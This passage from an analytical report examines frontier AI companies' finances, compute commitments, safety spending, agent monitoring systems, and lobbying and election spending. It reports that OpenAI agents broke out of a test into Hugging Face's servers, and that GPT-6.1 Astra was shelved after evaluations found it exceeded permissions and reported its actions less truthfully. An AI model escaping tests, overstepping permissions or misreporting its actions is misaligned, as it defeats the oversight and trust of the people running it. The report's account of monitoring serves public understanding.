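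They may be wrong. An investment manager told Krudy that the price was too high given the many unknowns, including how well Anthropic can keep competitors out. But a company can respond to the profits it expects long before it receives them. If the franchise value in the invented example at the start of the report were $1.5 trillion, the safety measure would be worth $4.55 billion to the company and the lobbying campaign $7.5 billion. The percentages in that example are still made up, but at this scale a company could justify spending billions on either, even in a year when it loses money.

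Investors and lenders also provide most of Anthropic's cash. In the first half of 2026 the company received $110.8 billion from financing and $3.9 billion from its operations, according to Parekh. The journalist Kai Williams reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that by the end of June it had larger cash reserves than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. The November sale brought in more, but not the full $81 billion, because existing holders sold some of the shares covered by Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and keep the proceeds.

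Political spending is small compared with these sums. The US drug industry spent a record amount on lobbying in 2025, equal to about two and a half days of Anthropic's revenue. A frontier AI company could match the entire drug industry's lobbying without ever having made an annual profit. It could also fund a great deal of safety research, so a lack of profit is a poor excuse for neglecting safety.

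Unlike profit, money from investors can stop suddenly, as lending did in 2008. OpenAI would be vulnerable to a similar shock, because it would have to cut costs by more than half to break even on its present revenue. Anthropic is less vulnerable, at least until payments on its contracts for computing power start to fall due.

### What the compute contracts do to spare cash

Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while the $390 billion Nvidia has promised its suppliers is about ten months of Nvidia's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing power.

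The payments stretch over almost 20 years. About $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of that month, so it can pay the first year's bill even if sales are lower than expected. The yearly payments then grow. According to Sacra's breakdown, about $447.5 billion falls due before 2031. That averages $105 billion a year, more than the $80 billion Sacra estimates for Anthropic's annual revenue based on October's sales.

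Tully examined seven contracts, worth $630 billion in total, in Anthropic's October prospectus and found that the company can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Most of the customers whose payments are supposed to cover these commitments can leave at any time. Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

The contracts make commercial sense because Anthropic expects them to replace the short-term computing power that pushed it into a loss in the third quarter, and they should raise its profits if demand keeps growing. But Anthropic has less spare cash than it appears to, because it has to pay for the contracts even if its revenue falls, as with the debts in Cohn and Wardlaw's study of workplace injuries.

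The contracts also make slowing down more expensive. If Anthropic stopped selling its models for a month because of a safety problem, it would lose the month's revenue and still owe an average of $5.8 billion for computing power. It could use some of the idle chips for safety research, but the research wouldn't cover the bill. A law that delayed new models would cost Anthropic money in the same way, so the contracts give it a stronger motive to oppose such a law.

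## What AI companies spend on safety

Long computing contracts give AI companies a reason to hurry, so it would be useful to know how much they spend on safety. None of the frontier AI companies appears to publish a safety budget. Epoch AI divides Anthropic's costs into computing power for research, other computing power and everything else, with no category for safety. Outsiders therefore rely on staff counts, publication counts and shares of computing power, all of which can mislead.

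### Counting staff

Parmy Olson (2026), in her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of the safety staff and xAI two or three, which would leave roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

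Mentat notes that the count doesn't define a safety role. Some employees do alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Others attack a model to find its weaknesses, block abusive users or write policy. A company could double its total by including the people who handle user complaints. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety probably isn't counted.

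The share of employees working on safety can also fall without anyone leaving. OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). If it hired no more safety staff, a safety staff of 200 would fall from a little under 5% of the company to 2.5%.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown across the whole field, which includes universities and charities as well as companies. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety researchers rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while the number of people in non-technical safety work, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500.

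### Counting publications

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an independent researcher collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. One of Google's Gemini models used the titles to estimate how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The researcher counted items rated as probably about safety as safety research, then fitted a curve for each company to see how the safety share had changed.

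Anthropic's share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The researcher concluded that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only on their recent output might rank them equally, despite Anthropic's reputation for being more safety-minded.

Anthropic's decline may not be real. The researcher suggests that its product teams may have started publishing more, and the count missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. The count also gave a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, and DeepMind's index includes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots.

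A company's publications can overstate how much of its research is about safety. Companies hide most of the research that improves their best models, because rivals would copy it, but they have less reason to hide safety research. If a company spent 5% of its research effort on safety and published all of that work, but only a tenth of the rest, about a third of its publications would be about safety.

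### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%.

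The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 and none of what it bought later. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power grows about threefold a year. At that rate, its computing budget would grow 27-fold in three years, and a fifth of the 2023 budget would be less than 1% of the 2026 budget.

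OpenAI later created a smaller group called Mission Alignment. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded that group too. The researchers may continue their work elsewhere in the company, but closing a team makes the work harder for outsiders to follow, and they can't check whether a company is keeping a pledge to support a team that no longer exists.

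### Newer figures on computing power

Anthropic published a more useful number in September 2026. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things the company thinks frontier companies should report, including how they divide their computing power.

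If serving customers took the same fraction of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter as in the first half of the year, about $7.2 billion of the nearly $10 billion bill was left for everything else. Six per cent of that is around $430 million, or 2.5% of the quarter's revenue. This rough estimate is probably a little high, because some of the $7.2 billion will have been spent on things other than research. It also leaves out salaries, and the July week may not have been typical.

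凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned that safety's share of computing power doesn't measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. A researcher can spend months studying how a small model deceives people and use very few chips.

The same disclosure describes how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. One system checks actions before they happen. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or upwards of 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. Nearly all of this work is automated, so a count of safety staff would leave it out.

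In August, OpenAI said that a similar system, which monitors its riskiest work, added about 20% to the computing cost of that work, and that it would not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The 20% applies only to the riskiest work, so if that work took a tenth of OpenAI's total computing power, monitoring it would take 2% of the total.

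Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose computing power as a measure partly because it is among the easiest research inputs to verify. The company also plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures from inside. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, are less optimistic about verification. They propose that companies log every job on their chips and separate capabilities work from everything else. They think a company under pressure could easily cheat a simple version of this, but that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. Their proposal would measure capabilities research rather than safety work, but an error that size is as large as the entire share Anthropic reports for safety.

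The share of research computing power that goes to safety also doesn't show whether that power was taken from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra computing power for safety from either source. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Taking some from capabilities research as well gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but under the main assumptions it lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. These numbers are illustrative, like those in Gan's earlier model of companies racing. The model implies that a company willing to give up sales could do much more safety research without falling behind.

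### Safety work that also sells

A company that wanted to publish an honest safety budget would struggle to decide what to include, because some safety work also improves products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly as safety research, to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It later helped turn rambling language models into ChatGPT, which has earned OpenAI a great deal of money.

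Much of today's safety work also has commercial uses. Businesses want agents that follow instructions and admit their mistakes, and so do researchers worried about losing control of AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing power in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Managers could reasonably label many of those experiments either safety or product development.

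Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is better evidence of a company's priorities, because the results may lead the company to make its product refuse more requests. But the company may still be protecting itself from lawsuits or a ban.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Revenue that a company gives up for safety is harder to relabel. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether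 the model did only the tasks it was permitted to do, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully.

OpenAI hasn't said what this cost. If the model would have raised revenue by 5%, as assumed earlier for Anthropic, OpenAI lost about $150 million in sales for every four weeks without it, based on its third-quarter revenue. The delay was fairly short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI may also have lost much of what it spent developing GPT-6.1, although some of that work could have gone into the next model.

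This is one of the clearest cases of a frontier company giving up sales for safety. OpenAI was making heavy losses at the time, so a company doesn't need profits to hold back a model, as long as investors keep funding it. OpenAI also had selfish reasons. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and lies about it, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Given OpenAI's prospects, another break-in could have cost it far more than $150 million.

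In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The same managers could have chosen to release Astra 6.1 without a regulator's approval.

OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer. Constantin reports that it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The causes were the Hugging Face break-in and a test on 7 August, after which OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, so the concern delayed the model for weeks at most.

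### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic gave up government business to keep limits on how Claude could be used. In 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wouldn't agree. In late February 2026 the government told its agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

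The contract was worth about four days of Anthropic's revenue at the time, but the label was a much greater threat. Anthropic's finance chief said in a court filing in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was asking a judge to block those actions, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year still reached $33.3 billion, and the publicity attracted many new individual users. The final cost may therefore be small, but Anthropic couldn't have known that when it refused.

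A federal judge ruled in August that the designation was unlawful, according to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors in its October prospectus.

Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain as short-term profit-seeking. Limits on surveillance don't make Claude more useful to the Pentagon, and a competitor was ready to take the work. The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit staff who care about such limits, a valuable advantage when skilled researchers are scarce. It also shows why resistance to government shouldn't always be counted as resistance to oversight, since the company was fighting the government to keep a restriction on its own product.

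### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic was loosening another commitment in the same month. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if their abilities got ahead of its safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. A 2024 revision allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

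The third version, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the danger of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Voss also attributes the change to competitive pressure.

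OpenAI has had a similar exception since April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

These exceptions have a reasonable justification. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan a cyberattack, blocking the same request on a safer model protects few people and sends customers to the rival. But the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the exception applies, and it will often have billions of dollars at stake in that decision. If several companies have such exceptions, the least careful one near the frontier can lead the others to loosen their safeguards.

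Anthropic changed its policy before its most profitable months, so rising profits can't have caused the change. The company had not reversed it by the October prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the prospectus how much it would pay for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal company to investors. Industry insiders told Mills that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026).

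OpenAI's behaviour in August and September is a partial counterexample. It slowed down, while Anthropic, the more profitable of the two, said it saw no need to. The obvious difference is that OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

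The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that they sent the letter to OpenAI's leadership before posting it publicly.

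Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. AI companies have secrets worth protecting, including methods that attackers could misuse, and an employee can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. METR had also published a detailed report on the break-in in late August, so OpenAI didn't stop the main findings from coming out. But the researchers' fear that colleagues will now keep quiet is plausible whichever account is right, because OpenAI's staff don't know exactly what the rules allow.

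Losing three people from a safety staff of about 200 would barely change the headcount. The harm would come from the warnings that the remaining staff decide not to give. The tobacco industry's research council had a large budget and capable scientists but still avoided the question that mattered most.

### Do richer companies do more?

The table compares four companies using the closest figures available. The grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. It gave no company higher than a C+ in winter 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Safety Culture*.

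| Company | Finances | Safety staff, March 2026 | Published share of computing power | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Parent earned over $130 billion in 2025 | Part of about 170, with Anthropic | None | C |
| Anthropic | Adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Part of about 170, with Google DeepMind | 6% of research, for one week in July 2026 | C+ |
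| OpenAI | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About 200 | 20% extra on its riskiest work | C+ |
| xAI | Loses money | 2 or 3 | None | D |

A company's wealth doesn't predict much about its spending on safety. Google makes by far the most profit but has published less about its safety spending than OpenAI, which makes no profit. Meta, which also makes enormous profits from advertising, got a D. OpenAI and xAI both lose money, but OpenAI reportedly has dozens of times as many safety staff as xAI. With so few companies to compare, a difference in founders or a recent accident can easily matter more than profit. Companies also get credit in the grades for publishing policies, which is much easier than following them.

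Comparing one company's spending over time would be better. Anthropic's spending on computing power rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You. Nobody outside the company knows what share went to safety in 2023. But even if half did, or about $217 million, the $430 million a quarter estimated above would be roughly eight times that amount over a year. So Anthropic's safety spending has almost certainly grown greatly in dollars.

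Investors provided most of the money for that growth, so it is weak evidence about profit. It also doesn't show that safety spending kept up with Anthropic's other spending. In the July week, Anthropic spent about $16 of computing power on other research and development for every dollar it spent on safety research, which gives safety a 6% share. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for companies to commit to a far higher share, 25%. If Anthropic published its share every quarter, outsiders could see whether it rises when profits do.

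## What AI companies spend on lobbying and elections

Outsiders know more about what AI companies spend on politics than on safety, because US law requires companies to report some of their political spending. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend more than $1 million a quarter on lobbying the federal government, a tiny share of their revenue. AI companies, executives and investors have put far more into elections, and some of that money has gone to candidates who want stricter rules for AI.

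### What a lobbying report contains

A company that employs federal lobbyists must file a report every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. In it, the company estimates its lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000 and names its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. New lobbyists must disclose their recent government jobs. One lobbyist Anthropic added in early 2026 had been the White House's liaison to the Senate under President Biden.

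As the drug industry's reports showed, a company doesn't have to state in its lobbying report which side it took or how much it spent on each issue. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names seven lobbyists and 25 subjects, from the Chip Security Act to "matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight". The report could look the same whether Anthropic had spent $1.9 million of its $1.97 million on fighting a safety law and $70,000 on energy policy, or the reverse.

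Issue One campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) describes Meta working behind the scenes to add legal immunity for the industry to a children's online safety bill. Meta's disclosure had to show only that it had lobbied on the bill, not what it had asked for.

Several kinds of political spending mostly stay out of the federal reports:

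- Lobbying of state governments, which companies report under each state's own rules. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) used New York's records to show that Anthropic first registered there in July 2025.

- Public relations and advice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes a defence company that pays a leading lobbying firm for help with its message on AI. The firm isn't registered to lobby for that company, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

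- Grants to universities and think tanks. These don't count as lobbying, although the cigarette companies showed how useful a research budget can be in a political fight.

- Gifts to politicians' projects. Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

Trade associations file their own reports, which are easy to overlook. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier.

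Companies can also choose between definitions of lobbying. Anthropic uses the one in the disclosure law, while Nvidia uses one from the tax code, which includes state lobbying but leaves out contacts with many federal officials. Their totals are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Lobbying by quarter

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Most of the 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The website Ithildin lists OpenAI's reports for 2025, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives yearly totals for the four larger companies. A dash marks a missing figure.

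| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Meta | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 | – | About 8.0 | – | – |
| April to June 2025 | 0.62 | About 0.9 | – | – | – | – |
| July to September 2025 | 0.92 | About 1.0 | – | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| October to December 2025 | 0.89 | About 0.8 | 1.46 | – | – | – |
| **All of 2025** | 2.99 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
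| January to March 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| April to June 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| July to September 2026 | – | – | – | 5.9 | – | – |

Other tallies differ, usually because they count more reports. Google's parent, Alphabet, files through several subsidiaries, and Issue One puts its total for April to June 2026 at $5.3 million, compared with $3.6 million in the table. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.18 million and $1.1 million in the last two quarters of 2025. Those figures would put Anthropic's 2025 total well above the $3.1 million that Axios reports, so they probably include separate reports from lobbying firms it hired. The table's estimates for those quarters are based on the Axios total.

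The same problem affects the most recent figure for the AI companies. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million or so on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million.

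Outside lobbying firms are the most likely explanation for the $1.7 million gap. Ithildin also adds these firms' reports to OpenAI's own, which raises OpenAI's total for late 2023 through the end of 2025 from $5.01 million to $6.95 million. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include what it pays outside firms in its report, and the firms then report the same money as income, so adding the two can count some of it twice. POGO's figure still shows that lobbying rose quickly over the summer, but it shouldn't go in the same row as the other figures.

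### What makes lobbying rise

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their lobbying more than richer companies have, which suggests that profit doesn't drive it. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Meta spent roughly $900,000 less in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

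Particular government decisions seem to explain lobbying spending better than revenue does. Nvidia's spending on lobbying rose sevenfold in 2025, when the government was deciding which chips the company could sell to China. It then levelled off in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia's revenue was still growing very fast. The White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, but the reports don't show whether lobbying was the reason.

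In early 2026 Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude, and its lobbyists discussed military purchasing and its "acceptable use policy" with Congress. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's most advanced models offline for a time. Some of the company's lobbying was therefore an attempt to keep selling its products at all. OpenAI's lobbying reports list copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, while Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety and privacy as well as AI.

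OpenAI and Anthropic are also catching up with older companies. Issue One notes that neither they nor Nvidia had any federal lobbyists four years ago. A company that goes from no lobbyists to seven will show rapid growth without spending much. Meta still spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined, according to the companies' own reports.

Companies outside the AI industry lobby on AI too. A Public Citizen study found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025 (described in Moore 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Some represented record companies and publishers that want AI developers to pay for copyrighted work. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government.

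### Lobbying compared with revenue

The table shows each company's lobbying spending per $1 million of revenue in the same quarter. The quarters differ by company because lobbying and revenue figures aren't both available for every company at the same time. For Nvidia, the table uses average quarterly lobbying over the first three quarters of 2025 and revenue for the quarter that ended in October.

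| Company | Quarter | Lobbying | Revenue | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to March 2026 | $1.02 million | $5.7 billion | $180 |
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | $11.6 billion | $170 |
| Meta | July to September 2025 | $5.8 million | $51.2 billion | $113 |
| Google (Alphabet) | July to September 2025 | $3.6 million | $102.3 billion | $35 |
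| Microsoft | July to September 2025 | $2.0 million | $77.7 billion | $26 |
| Nvidia | August to October 2025 | About $1.1 million | $57.0 billion | $20 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly four-fifths less on lobbying for each dollar of revenue than it had a year earlier. Its revenue was about 14 times as high, while its lobbying spending slightly less than tripled.

These ratios show that lobbying doesn't take money away from safety work. On the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research probably used around $430 million of computing power in the third quarter, more than 200 times what the company spent on lobbying in the second quarter.

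But the ratios don't show that lobbying has little effect, because a meeting with a senator costs about the same whether a bill would cost the company $1 million or $10 billion. For example, if a law would have made Anthropic double its safety computing, and $2 million of lobbying delayed the law by a quarter, that lobbying would have prevented $430 million of safety work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this.

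Even a very rich company may have little reason to spend much more on lobbying. The six companies in the table already employed 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, and members have limited time for meetings. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune that companies mainly want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". A company that wants different people in Congress has to spend on elections.

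### Who paid for the two election networks

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, American companies and rich individuals have been able to spend as much as they like on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. They usually spend through super PACs, which must name their donors and may not give money to candidates. Donors can also fund nonprofits that don't have to name them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to both kinds of group before the 2026 midterm elections.

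The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and pre-emption, a single national law that would override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network had raised $125 million by February 2026, according to Moore.

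Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. By February, Anthropic had also given $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, and it has barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. The restriction may make less difference than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff, research and lobbying, other donors can put more of their own money into campaigns.

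Each network has separate groups for Democrats and Republicans, so each could support friendly candidates in both parties. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the fight as one between competing visions within the industry. Leading the Future raised an enormous sum before Public First had raised much, but Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

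Campaign Legal Center complains that a tiny group of donors drowns out everyone else. Having AI money on both sides doesn't fully address that complaint, because people who wanted stricter rules for reasons Anthropic doesn't share had no comparable funding.

Meta put $65 million into its own super PACs, which focus on state elections. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Anthropic's employees have a more conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, to which each can give up to $5,000 a year for candidates of either party, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

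Much of this money came from individuals rather than company accounts, so a company's profits are a poor guide to the spending. OpenAI has never made an annual profit, but Brockman's stake in it is worth a fortune because investors expect large profits later, and he can spend part of that fortune on elections now. The donors behind Leading the Future are acting on franchise value, as the theory at the start of the report predicts. But the theory doesn't predict which side donors will take. Anthropic has an even larger valuation than OpenAI and has funded the opposite side.

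### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The biggest fight between the networks was over one seat in the House of Representatives. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI companies. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner almost always wins the seat.

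Sledge analyzed campaign finance records and found that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan gives a slightly higher total, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. The counts may use different cut-off dates or include different allied groups.

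Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member who had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent about half as much as the other side and could claim to have kept the co-author of a state AI law out of Congress, but it hadn't replaced a supporter of regulation with an opponent.

One primary can't show how many votes the spending changed. Lasher might have won anyway, and spending of this size can backfire if voters resent it. The spending also gave Bores, a little-known state legislator, a great deal of free publicity.

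The more important effect may be on politicians who weren't in the race. A state legislator thinking of writing an AI law now knows it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. The legislator also knows that supporters of regulation might spend $15 million in reply, which wouldn't have been true if the whole industry had been on one side.

### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were almost certain to win. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

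The exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. That night, voters around the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Over the election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan took from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

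Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Its own record wasn't much better, since most of the Republicans that either network supported in the closest races lost. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so many of these candidates would probably have lost whatever their views on AI. The data-centre votes are clearer evidence of public opinion, but people can oppose a data centre because it is noisy and raises their electricity bills without caring how OpenAI tests its models.

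The groups' supporters prefer to measure success across every race. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, which raised a very large sum to spend against its opponents and in support of its allies in both parties. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%.

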